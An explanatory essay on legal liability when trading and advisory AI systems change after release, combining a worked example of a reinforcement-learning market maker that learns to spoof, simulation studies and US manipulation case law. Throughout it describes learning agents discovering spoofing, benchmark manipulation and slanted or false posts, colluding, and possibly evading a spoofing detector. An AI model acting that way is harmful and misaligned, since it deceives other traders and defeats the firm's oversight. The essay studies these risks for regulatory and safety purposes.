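# Who is responsible when a trading or advisory system changes after release

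## How a deployed system changes, and why the law notices

Banks, trading firms and investment advisers use software to decide what to buy and sell, at what price, and what to recommend to clients. A firm normally tests and approves such a system before release. The system's behaviour can later depart from what the firm approved, because the model keeps learning from live trades, a supplier replaces part of the system, or the market changes around it. Drift means any such departure, whatever its cause. It creates a legal difficulty largely because liability for market abuse or bad advice mostly depends on what some person did, knew or failed to check, and the breach may happen months after the people involved did their work.

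### A market maker that flips on day twelve

Take a firm that runs a market-making agent. A market maker posts a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher price at which it will sell, and it earns the gap. An agent, in machine learning, is a program that picks among actions and adjusts its choices according to the reward each one brings, a method known as reinforcement learning. This agent keeps a number, Q, for each behaviour open to it, as an estimate of what that behaviour earns. After every try it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

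Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value (Q). Once a day it tries a different action, because without exploration it could never correct a wrong estimate.

On approval day ordinary quoting has a value of 1.0, and it goes on earning 1.0, so that number stays put. A second behaviour, placing large orders and cancelling them almost at once, has a value of 0. Anyone who tests the agent that day sees a system that quotes. But the second behaviour in fact earns 1.4 each time, because other traders take the large orders for real demand and move their prices, and the agent's smaller order on the other side of the market then fills on better terms. The first trial lifts the estimate to 0.14 and the second to 0.266. After n trials it is

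1.4(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which gives 0.96 after eleven trials and just over 1.00 after twelve. From then on the agent places and cancels large orders at every opportunity instead of once a day. Nobody touched the code, and nobody ever wrote that strategy into it.

The date of the flip depends on settings that people chose. If the developer had made the agent move a twentieth of the way at each step, the flip would have taken 25 trials. If the firm had allowed twelve exploratory trials a day, it would have happened on the first day. It would never have happened if the firm had penalized the agent enough for cancelled orders to bring the reward below 1.0. The order log also contained eleven isolated instances from before the flip, which anyone checking it could have found.

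The agent's orders now look like spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they execute. The example is invented but plausible. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, describes almost the same thing in a hypothetical case study. An agent trained to get good execution finds that large, quickly cancelled orders on the opposite side improve its chance of a fill. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) reports that learning agents have already found profitable price manipulation in simulation.

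Article 9 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms engaged in algorithmic trading to validate their algorithms once a year and to write a report on the result. If a firm had validated this agent on approval day, and the flip came twelve days later, its next report would not have been due for more than eleven months. Other articles require real-time monitoring, so the firm would have had duties in between, but the yearly check alone would have missed the change.

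### Five causes of changed behaviour

In the example, the cause was online learning, where a system updates its parameters (the numbers inside a model that training sets) from live data while it is in use. All the human acts come before the change. A developer wrote the update rule, and the deploying firm, meaning the regulated firm that uses the model, switched it on. The change then happens in many small steps. The code is the same on day 12 as on day 1, so the only direct record of the change is the sequence of parameter values, which the firm has only if it saved them. Some designs narrow the problem by limiting which parts of a model can learn, or how much. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes freezing some layers of a neural network while others keep training, so an investigator would at least know which parts could not have changed. It also describes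 elastic weight consolidation, which keeps the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks close to their old values.

Scheduled retraining and fine-tuning happen away from the market. Staff, or an automatic process they set up, train the model further on recent data, and the firm releases the result as a new version. The firm then has a release date, two versions to compare and, if it is well run, a test report. If the market maker's parameters were frozen during the week and retrained each weekend on that week's five exploratory trials, the estimate for the cancelled orders would be 0.57 in the first new version, 0.91 in the second and 1.11 in the third. The flip would still happen, but in a version the firm had released.

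Nasdaq's system for one type of order shows that retraining can leave a detailed record. These orders wait briefly before they can trade, which shields patient investors from faster traders, and Nasdaq wanted a reinforcement-learning model to set the wait for each stock every 30 seconds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, approved the plan in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), in effect approving the limits within which the model could change. Nasdaq undertook to retrain the model weekly, outside market hours, and to discard any new version that did worse than the old one. Between retrainings, the same facts would produce the same decision. Nasdaq would keep a copy of every past version for the SEC to inspect, and would warn traders whenever it expected a new version to shift the results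 by 10 percent or more. In normal conditions the wait had to stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. Nasdaq would need fresh approval to change that range or the 142 kinds of data the model considers, but not to change the weight the model gives to each of them.

A firm that retrains a model does not have to deploy the result. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) tests a gate for models that forecast crypto markets. The gate compares each retrained model with the one in service on data that arrived after training. Over 48 weeks, it blocked 414 of 528 proposed replacements, and the forecasts were better than under automatic replacement. Such a gate is useful to lawyers because every change that goes through has a date and a stated reason.

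When a vendor updates a model, someone outside the deploying firm makes the change. The vendor picks the date and holds most of the record, such as training data, test results and release notes. The deploying firm may have only a version number, and not even that if its software always calls the vendor's newest model. Trading agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, are exposed to this. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two fleets of such agents over six months. The production fleet runs on two Qwen 3.7 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, partly because of price. In a replay of recorded market situations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen 3.7 Plus. The models' choices were about equally good in this test, all close to chance, but the models differed in how consistently they repeated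 a choice. A firm that tracked only performance might not notice if one model replaced another.

Courts are most familiar with changes that an employee makes to a system's parameters. A particular person alters a limit, a threshold or a learning rate at a particular time, as an employee of the investment adviser Two Sigma did to models in live use. Working controls produce a log of who made the change and who approved it, and a missing log becomes evidence against the firm.

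Data drift involves no act. The market or the clients change, and a model identical to the approved one behaves or performs differently. For example, a frozen quoting model that withdraws its orders whenever prices jump will cancel far more orders in a turbulent week than it did in the calm months when the firm tested it. To surveillance software that counts cancellations, it may start to resemble the agent in the example. The firm can use the model file to prove that nobody altered the model, but it can only estimate afterwards when the change began, using market data and its own monitoring reports. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, treats this as the usual condition of deployed systems, which developers train, freeze and release into a changing world, and proposes letting them continue to learn. That would replace data drift with the kind of drift in the twelve-day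 example, so a firm cannot escape the problem just by freezing its models or by leaving them unfrozen.

### Who might answer, and for what degree of fault

Several parties have a role between the update rule and the cancelled orders. The developer built or trained the model. A vendor sold or rented it, and is often the developer too. The deploying firm put it into use, and a supervisor there, usually a desk head or compliance manager, was responsible for overseeing it. A broker may have passed the orders to the exchange, and US rules require brokers that provide market access to run their own risk checks on orders. The customer is the person whose money or account the system trades. Customers are often the victims, but one who rents a trading bot and picks its settings can also be a defendant. These roles can overlap. For example, a proprietary trading firm that builds its own models is both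 developer and deploying firm. FMSB recommends that every market-facing agent have one named owner for the code and another for its use in the business. This good-practice advice isn't binding, but following it would make the responsible person much quicker to find.

What a prosecutor, regulator or private claimant must prove about these people varies with the rule. The degrees of fault run from none at all up to deliberate wrongdoing, and the day-12 orders look different at each:

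- Strict liability requires only the forbidden result. The firm answers for the orders however careful it was.
- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take, such as never checking cancellations after release.
- Recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care, in the face of a danger that is known or too obvious to miss. A manager who muted an alert after it had fired eleven times would be at risk here.
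- Knowledge means that someone saw what the agent was doing, understood it and let it run.
- Intent means that someone wanted the result, for example by setting the agent to explore cancelled orders so that it would mislead other traders.

The main US securities fraud provision requires scienter, a guilty state of mind that includes intent, knowledge and, in most courts, recklessness. A firm that was only negligent therefore does not violate it, although the firm may still have broken a rule on supervision or controls.

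Which rule applies depends partly on who brings the case. The SEC brings civil cases over securities and investment advisers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) does the same for futures and other derivatives, where Congress has banned spoofing by name. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the SEC oversees, writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes and must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt. Bank supervisors, chiefly the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examine how banks control their models and can demand changes before anything has gone wrong. None of these bodies has a separate code for systems that learn. Ruppert, writing as a senior FINRA official in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, says that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology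 neutral and still apply when firms use AI agents.

### How far firms use systems that learn while live

The term "online" training can be misleading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning research, online training nearly always takes place inside a simulator. The policy that is then released usually has frozen parameters. A firm can therefore truthfully say that it trained an agent online even if the agent has never learned from a live trade.

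In 2022, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, examined the trading systems of a small sample of high-frequency firms. According to its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, between 80 and 100 percent of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures contained some machine learning. Firms used almost all of it to predict prices. Programmers had hard-coded the responses to those predictions, such as sending, amending or cancelling an order, and no firm in the sample used reinforcement learning in practice. But the firms regularly updated their models' weights, which the AFM noted could change how an algorithm behaved. It also thought that reinforcement learning algorithms would probably learn to manipulate markets once firms adopted them. The AFM warned against generalising from its sample, and the findings are now four years old, so they may be out of date.

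Practitioners gave a similar picture in February 2026, when FMSB found AI mostly in modules that feed a larger trading system, for instance with price forecasts or measures of liquidity, while conventional code and human traders kept control of the orders. It described more autonomous and adaptive set-ups as "not currently observed" in market-facing use. FMSB's members are the firms in question, so they have an interest in sounding well controlled, but they are also well placed to know what is in use. The review is less clear-cut on live updating. Another of its illustrative case studies has a currency dealer whose models for price, risk and market impact all update on live data, with reinforcement learning helping to set client prices. FMSB considers existing controls adequate for this, and says the updating models should go through the same procedures as any other model that updates in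 real time. That wording suggests that its members are already familiar with such models, though FMSB does not say how many firms run them.

LLM agents have moved faster than that review anticipated. It said that firms were not understood to be using generative AI in direct trading. By September 2026, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* had six months of records from agents trading directly, at least outside the large dealers that FMSB speaks for, but it describes reinforcement learning on the stream of production decisions as still the next step. Ruppert reports that FINRA's member firms are moving agents from discussion to "early practical deployment", and lists trade execution agents among the types the industry is starting to explore.

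Figures for the use of "agentic AI" are a poor guide to how many deployed systems change after release, because an agent that plans and acts by itself may have parameters that never change. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put its use at 52 percent of finance firms, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. In the same article, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Autonomy raises its own difficulty, since a human cannot approve every action, but that is separate from whether the system in use is still the one the firm tested.

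So financial firms today probably retrain most of their learning systems offline and release them again at short intervals, with some live updating in the models that estimate prices and costs. None of these sources documents a regulated firm whose agent rewrites its own order-placing strategy from live trades, as the twelve-day market maker does. There is less evidence on investment advice. FINRA lists conversational agents that draw on several of a firm's systems to answer requests, but does not say whether any of them learns from clients' responses, and the Dutch and FMSB work covers only trading. An advisory system is perhaps more likely to drift because of a vendor's update or a change in its clients than through its own learning.

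## What learning agents have done in simulated markets

The market maker in the twelve-day example learned to spoof because its invented market made spoofing profitable. Several researchers have tested whether learners with more choices, in more detailed markets, also learn to spoof. They use simulations because an agent that tried manipulation on a real exchange could break the law. A simulation usually has a model exchange, a group of artificial traders that follow fixed rules, and one learner that pursues a reward. The results depend largely on the artificial traders and the reward, which differ considerably between experiments.

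### Moving the price with ordinary trades

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes the simplest test. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering them. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Candidates were rewarded for profit, with any shares left at the end counted at a fixed "fundamental" value. The 900 other traders formed their expectations from that fundamental value, the recent price trend and random noise. The algorithm went through this market 15 million times, with 10,000 candidates in each of 1,500 generations.

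The winning list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. The other traders followed the trend and kept pushing the price up while the learner bought very little. Then the learner sold at the higher prices. Mizuta calls this market manipulation, and nobody had suggested it to the algorithm. It is less clear that it would count as manipulation under the law, because every trade was real and the learner spread no false information.

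Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once, so it shows that a search for profit can end this way, but not how easily. The simulated market was also easy to exploit, because each trader's weight on the recent trend could be as high as 100, while the weights on fundamental value and noise could not exceed 1. The resulting list of trades was fitted to one fixed sequence of random numbers, so nobody could apply it to another market.

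Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a learner whose strategy does carry over to fresh data. They replaced the crowd of traders with a formula for price impact, the amount by which a trade moves the price. In their formula a trade of v units shifts the price permanently by

θ|v|^0.1

where θ is a constant. The shift is upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Because of the small exponent, twenty purchases of one unit each lift the price by 20θ, while a single sale of twenty units lowers it by only about 1.35θ. So buying in small pieces and selling in one go can be profitable, as long as the immediate cost of trading, which grows with the square of the trade's size, doesn't eat up the gain.

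The learner used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace a table of estimates like Q. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it had to start and finish each round of 21 steps with no holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

In 1,000 fresh rounds, this strategy made a small but statistically significant profit when volatility was low (0.002 per step) or intermediate (0.003). At the intermediate level it beat a conventional method that used the correct formula with constants estimated from 5,000 trades. At the highest level, 0.0168, no method made a significant profit, even with the exact constants, because random price movements swamped the gain. This last result may offer little reassurance about real stocks. The authors derived 0.0168 from data on Microsoft shares, but they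 seem to have applied the volatility of a whole order to each of its 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it comes to about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the intermediate level, where the learner made a profit.

A bigger problem with reading this as a test of an agent told only to make money is that the reward favoured buying in itself. The reward at each step was the price times the quantity traded, minus a trading cost, and purchases counted as positive. The agent also had to finish with no holdings, which forced it to sell at the end. When the sign was reversed, it sold first instead. The agent did find a profitable trade size, but the reward and the rule about holdings did much to shape its strategy. Mizuta's cruder experiment is better evidence of how an agent behaves when profit is its only goal.

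### What a backtest leaves out

Mizuta also ran the genetic algorithm in a backtest, where a strategy trades against recorded prices. This is the usual way to evaluate a trading system. The manipulation disappeared, and the winning candidate mostly bought shares when they were priced below their fundamental value. The learner's purchases can't change recorded prices, so it can't discover that pushing the price up would be profitable. Mizuta concludes that firms need not worry about an agent discovering manipulation by itself as long as it learns from backtests.

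That is reassuring only about training. If the agent keeps learning after release, it gets feedback from a market that reacts to it, perhaps for the first time. A backtest is also a poor approval test for such an agent. If the firm in the twelve-day example had tested its market maker against recorded prices, the agent's estimate for large, quickly cancelled orders would have stayed near 0 however long the test ran, because the traders in a recording can't mistake those orders for real demand. The agent would have passed the test but could have started spoofing after twelve trials in a live market.

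Historical data can still pose a risk. A developer can use them to estimate how other traders respond to orders, build those responses into a model, and train an agent on the model. The agent can then learn that its orders influence other people without placing a live order.

### Spoofing from harmless-looking actions

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) starts with the order books of six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. An order book is the list of buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange. When the waiting buy orders greatly outweigh the sell orders, other traders tend to expect the price to rise and hurry to buy, so a waiting sell order fills sooner. For Cisco, an order to sell at the best available price had an 18 percent chance of filling within five seconds when buy orders dominated, 10 percent when the book was balanced, and 7 percent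 when sell orders dominated.

The learner in their model is a market maker. It can place a small or a large order on either side of the book, trade immediately, or wait. None of these actions is spoofing in itself. The authors count it as spoofing when a large order on one side comes just before an order on the other side. The reward at each step is

change in wealth − αq²

where q is the inventory the market maker holds and α expresses how much it dislikes holding inventory. The authors prove that if the chances of a fill follow a pattern like Cisco's, then for some range of α the policy with the highest reward includes spoofing. Any algorithm that succeeds in learning the best policy will therefore spoof. They found such a range for every stock they considered, and spoofing became more frequent as α fell.

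A firm would probably regard α as an ordinary risk setting. Someone who lowered it after release to let the market maker hold a little more stock could unknowingly move the agent from honest quoting into spoofing.

The model understates the risk of spoofing because at most one unit of the large order can fill, while a real spoofer risks having the whole order fill. Cartea and colleagues also find that the market maker is sometimes better off if its large order fills, because it can resell quickly while the order book is still imbalanced. In the case they plot for Amazon, spoofing was worthwhile only under those conditions. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of spoofing that requires an intent to cancel.

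Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, had learners trade in a busier simulated market. It had 500 traders who placed somewhat random orders, 500 who bought or sold when the price strayed from their own estimate of the stock's value, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Large orders can fool the fast traders. Byrd first added a hand-coded spoofer and used its orders to train a detector that scores any sequence of twenty order actions from 0 (innocent) to 1 (spoofing). Byrd then introduced the learners, which used Q-learning, a fuller version of the method in the twelve-day example. Their reward was realized profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

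One learner could only buy, sell or do nothing. An unconstrained learner could also place bids slightly below the current price, refresh them and cancel them. Two guided learners had the same actions as the unconstrained one, but Byrd used the detector's score to steer their behavior. For one, Byrd multiplied the reward from a profitable trade by (1 − the detector's score). For the other, Byrd made an action less likely if it would raise the score. The table gives averages per simulated day. The last column shows the loss per order-book trader, excluding the fastest, which Byrd reports separately.

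| Trader | Profit | Detector score | Loss per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, honest | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Hand-coded, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Guided through its choice of action | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

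The unconstrained learner discovered spoofing although nothing in its reward pointed to it, and made more from it than the hand-coded spoofers did at most of the order sizes Byrd tried. Withholding the extra actions prevented this but made the learner's profit much smaller. However, Byrd had checked beforehand that these actions made a profitable spoofing strategy possible. The profits are also unrealistic, because the order-book traders each lost about $750,000 a day and kept trading in the same way, which no real firm would do for long.

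Byrd presents the guided learners as a success. They have low detector scores and avoid the unconstrained learner's occasional catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when spoof orders filled by accident. But they earned around 50 times as much as the restricted learner, and the order-book traders lost around 50 times as much to them as to the restricted learner. Some of that may be legitimate profit from a wider choice of orders. The guided learners may also have found ways to mislead the order-book traders that the detector doesn't recognize, since it was trained on only one family of hand-coded spoofers. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognizes. A firm using this method would want to test the agent with a second detector not used in training.

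### Losing on the trades and winning on the benchmark

A benchmark is a published number, such as an average price or an interest rate, used to calculate payments under other contracts. Suppose an agent buys a security at prices above its fair value, which loses $40,000 but raises the benchmark by $0.10. The agent's firm also holds a contract that pays according to the benchmark on one million units, so it gains $100,000 on that contract, for a net gain of $60,000.

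An agent rewarded for the combined result of its trades and its position receives +60,000 and repeats the manipulation, while an agent rewarded only for its trades receives −40,000 and stops. In general, the manipulation is profitable when the size of the position times the change in the benchmark is greater than the trading loss, which here means any position above 400,000 units.

The incentive to manipulate the benchmark can therefore appear after approval. If the firm had held only 200,000 units on approval day, the same trades would have lost $20,000 overall, and the agent would have left the benchmark alone in a test. If the position later grew to a million units, manipulation would become profitable, even though nobody had changed the agent or its reward formula. An agent that was still learning could then start manipulating the benchmark. A frozen agent could too, if it takes the firm's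 position as an input and was trained on large positions.

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades. The manipulator's payoff was its trading result plus or minus 40 times the benchmark, though it could never hold more than ten units of the security. The researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves instead of using machine learning. The strategy shifted its order prices by a fixed amount in whichever direction of the benchmark would benefit it, and they searched for the amount that gave the highest payoff. Every market setting they tried had an equilibrium in which this amount was 2,500, for a security worth about 100,000. The shift worsened the manipulator's trading result but raised its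 total payoff.

The ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator traded with them at prices that favored them. The losers were outsiders on the other side of the benchmark contracts, who might never trade in that market. Shearer and colleagues point out that the traders in the market therefore have no incentive to help stop the manipulation.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning and report the same pattern of lower trading profits and a larger gain from the benchmark, as expected from the arithmetic. The learner didn't have to work out that its firm had an interest in the benchmark, because its reward already included that interest. For a firm, the practical question is whether anyone has tied the agent's reward to the profits of other desks. A bonus-style reward based on the whole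 firm's results might seem sensible, but it would create that link.

In some simulations, the designers build in even more of the result. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) includes traders rewarded for following momentum and for high turnover, to model retail behaviour and manipulation. This may be useful for studying the effects of such traders, but it can't show that a trader rewarded only for profit would become one. The same is true of a 2016 experiment by Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang, which, according to Tsaknaki and colleagues, gave the learner ready-made manipulative actions and tested when they would be worth using.

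### Posts instead of orders

Manipulation can also work through words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a reinforcement-learning agent chose how many shares to buy or sell about every 30 seconds, along with a sentiment score between −1 and 1. A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, turned the score into a social media post about the stock. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and used a fixed rule to trade according to their tone. The rest of the market was a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it was not told what the sentiment score did.

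The agent learned to choose the tone of its posts so that the other trader moved the price in the agent's favour. Its average daily profit rose 50 percent, from about $533 without the posts to $803 with them, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. Some posts were false as well as slanted. One described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened, although nobody had asked the language model to invent anything.

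The 50 percent figure comes from the same hour of trading the agent had practised on. When Byrd tested the agent alone on a later part of the same day, its average profit was only about $20, so most of what it had learned about trading applied only to the practice hour. The other trader also never learned to ignore the posts. The language model only wrote what the learner requested, so the experiment provides little evidence about the production agents described earlier, in which a language model chooses the trades.

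### Learning before release and learning after it

In nearly all of these experiments, the researcher evaluated the agent after it had learned. Byrd's spoofing learner trained for ten simulated days before a ten-day test, and Tsaknaki's trained for 500 rounds before a 1,000-round test. The closest real case is a firm that releases an agent that already manipulates. That firm could have caught the problem before release by running a simulation in which other traders react to the agent's orders. None of these experiments follows an agent that, like the twelve-day market maker, passes its approval test and later learns to manipulate.

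The same update rules would work on live trades, but an agent in use gets less experience and loses real money when it fails. It could not match Mizuta's 15 million runs, though it could complete the 500 rounds in Tsaknaki and colleagues' work. If each round lasted 0.39 of a trading day, the average length of a large order in their calibration, an agent trading one stock would need 195 trading days, or about nine months. An agent that pooled its experience across many stocks could finish much sooner, perhaps before the firm's next annual validation. However, none of these simulated markets includes a surveillance team, which in a live market might intervene while the agent is still experimenting.

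Cartea and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a study of collusion, where traders who should compete act together. They put two learning market makers into the same market. When the two learned offline, before trading, they sometimes coordinated their spoofing and sometimes got in each other's way, depending on the inventory each started with. When they learned online, they came to coordinate without any agreement or instruction to cooperate, for example with one taking advantage of the other's spoof orders. A firm that tests its agent alone would miss this, since it depends on a competitor's agent learning at the same time.

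Nobody knows how often any of this happens in real markets. The researchers chose markets where manipulation could be profitable, and mostly gave the victims no chance to adapt. Still, the opportunity to profit isn't purely an artefact of simulation. Cartea and colleagues used real fill rates. They also cite a study by Lee, Eom and Park of trading records from the Korea Exchange, in which people had already made substantial extra profits from spoofing, the strategy the learning agents found.

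Published experiments have shown, since 2022 at the latest, that an agent rewarded for profit and able to place and cancel orders can learn to spoof in a simulated market that reacts to it. This matters legally when nobody chose the strategy, because the question becomes whether the firm could have foreseen the outcome. A firm that releases such an agent with live updating switched on would struggle to argue that spoofing was unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted when it would happen. A firm has a much stronger argument if its model only forecasts prices and conventional code places the orders.

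## Manipulation and intent: what must be proved

Mizuta's algorithm pushed up a simulated price by buying shares, then sold once other traders had followed the trend. If a person did this on a real exchange, a prosecutor could not win just by proving the trades and the price rise. Every trade moves the price a little, and Dolgopolov notes in *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets* that several US courts have recognized that price impact alone does not make trading manipulative. The trader's purpose usually does. A regulator therefore has to identify a person and prove their intent, which is difficult even with human traders and fixed algorithms.

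### The main US offences

The United States has several manipulation offences under different statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 cover securities such as shares. The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures, swaps and, to a lesser extent, the underlying commodities.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates real or apparent active trading in a security, or moves its price | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
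| Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation or deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(1) | A scheme to defraud in the offer or sale of a security | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property in an offer or sale through a materially false or misleading statement | Negligence |
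| Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | A practice in an offer or sale that operates as a fraud on the buyer | Negligence |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) (spoofing) | Placing a bid or offer on a regulated futures exchange | Intent, at that moment, to cancel it before execution |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulation or deception in connection with a swap, future or commodity | Intent or recklessness |
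| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Using an ability to influence prices to cause an artificial price | Specific intent to cause an artificial price |

Specific intent means that the person wanted that particular result. An artificial price is one that legitimate supply and demand did not produce. The table gives the minimum a regulator must prove in a civil case. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully or, for spoofing, knowingly.

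Section 9(a)(2), which Cosme (2019) sets out in full in *Regulating High-Frequency Trading*, applies to "transactions" made "for the purpose of inducing" other people to buy or sell. It seems the natural provision for manipulated share prices, but a spoofer's large orders rarely become transactions. The SEC treats cancelled orders as transactions anyway. Mark, in *Spoofing and Layering*, considers that position open to doubt, though defendants have seldom tested it in court.

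The scienter requirement in section 10(b) comes from *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had defrauded investors for years, and they sued its auditor, Ernst & Ernst, for carelessly failing to discover the fraud. The Court held that carelessness wasn't enough, because it read the statute's phrase "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" as describing deliberate conduct. It called "manipulative" "virtually a term of art" for intentional or willful conduct that deceives investors by artificially affecting prices. The Court left open whether recklessness is enough, and most appeals courts have since decided that it is.

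In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the SEC sought a court order against Peter Aaron, a supervisor at a brokerage firm. Two salesmen there were making false claims about a company to sell its shares, and Aaron did little to stop them after the company's lawyer told him. The Supreme Court held that the SEC had to prove scienter under section 17(a)(1), but only negligence under 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3). The words "scheme, or artifice to defraud" in 17(a)(1) imply a guilty mind. Section 17(a)(2) covers obtaining money through an untrue statement, which a person can do by mistake. Section 17(a)(3) covers a practice that "operates" as a fraud, a word that refers to the practice's effect on the buyer.

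This gives the SEC a possible case against a firm whose system drifts. Suppose the market maker in the twelve-day example sells shares to people who took its large orders for real demand. The SEC could argue under section 17(a)(3) that this practice operated as a fraud on the buyers, and that the firm was negligent in failing to notice. The SEC has already used section 17(a) in spoofing cases, but against people it accused of deliberate schemes. Section 17(a)(3) also protects only buyers, so the argument would not cover the half of the time when the market maker is buying from misled sellers. And a judge might not accept that orders were a "fraud or deceit" if nobody meant them to mislead.

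Futures law has no manipulation offence based on negligence. The spoofing ban requires intent, and the CFTC said in its 2013 guidance that reckless trading does not violate it. Rule 180.1, which the CFTC modelled on Rule 10b-5, is broader because its text explicitly covers recklessness and it does not require an artificial price. But Mark points out that if courts require specific intent for open-market trades under Rule 10b-5, defendants can argue that the same should apply to Rule 180.1.

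A violation of Rule 180.2 is the hardest to prove. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the trading firm DRW placed bids in the minutes when an exchange set the daily price of an interest-rate future, and it profited when that price rose. The judge accepted that DRW wanted to affect the price, but found that it honestly believed the contract was worth more than its market price. The CFTC lost because it proved neither that the resulting price was artificial nor that DRW intended it to be.

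### When each trade is lawful in itself

In a wash sale, the same person is on both sides of the trade, and account records can prove that the trade is a sham. Open-market manipulation uses genuine orders that anyone can accept and that expose the trader to real losses. Two traders might send identical orders just before the close, one because a client wants the shares and the other to raise the closing price. Their orders look the same in the exchange's records, so proving manipulation depends mostly on proving intent.

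*United States v. Mulheren* (1991) shows how difficult it can be to prove intent. Ivan Boesky wanted to sell a large stake in Gulf & Western back to the company at $45 a share, slightly above the market price. He told the trader John Mulheren that it would be great if the stock traded at $45, and Mulheren replied, "I understand." The next morning Mulheren bought 75,000 shares, the price reached $45, and Boesky sold. A jury convicted Mulheren, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction. The judges doubted that genuine purchases could be fraud at all. They assumed for the sake of argument that buying shares solely to move the price was illegal, but found too little evidence that this was Mulheren's only purpose. He could have bought the shares as an investment, or as a favour to Boesky without knowing about the planned sale.

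Since then, appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bad purpose is enough to make a trade manipulative. The SEC considers genuine trades manipulative if the trader's sole intent is to move the price. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted this view in 2001 and again in *Koch v. SEC* (2015). Donald Koch, an investment adviser, had bought thinly traded bank shares just before the market closed at the end of the month so that his clients' statements would show higher values. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

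The Third Circuit took a narrower view in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001). Douglas Colkitt had borrowed money under notes that the lender could convert into shares, receiving more shares if the price fell. When the lender sold the stock short, betting on a fall, Colkitt refused to honour the notes and accused it of manipulation. The court ruled for the lender because the lender's sales were real and it had not put any inaccurate information into the market.

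The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007), where a company blamed its falling share price on short selling by holders of its convertible stock. The court defined manipulation as market activity meant to deceive investors about how other participants value a security. Heavy short selling during a fall in price did not prove manipulation, because the sellers might simply have expected the fall. But the court acknowledged that sometimes only scienter distinguishes manipulation from legitimate trading.

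That last point makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Mark describes two district court decisions from 2008 that reconciled the tests. They treated a purchase made solely to move the price as inaccurate information in itself, because it falsely implies a legitimate economic reason to buy. This is reasonable for a human buyer but harder to apply to a learned strategy, because the only false thing about the order is the purpose behind it, and the order may have had no human purpose. In that case, a court would need other evidence that the order misled people, such as a pattern of large orders that almost never fill.

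The Second Circuit has since moved closer to the SEC. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), it held that genuine open-market trades can be manipulative if the trader intends to manipulate the market. In *SEC v. Lek Securities*, the SEC accused traders at a Ukrainian firm of layering, a form of spoofing with orders at several price levels, and of trading shares to move the prices of related options. The traders reached US markets through the broker Lek. In 2017 a judge rejected the argument that such open-market trading could not be manipulation, and in 2019 a jury found for the SEC. The traders' appeal failed in 2022.

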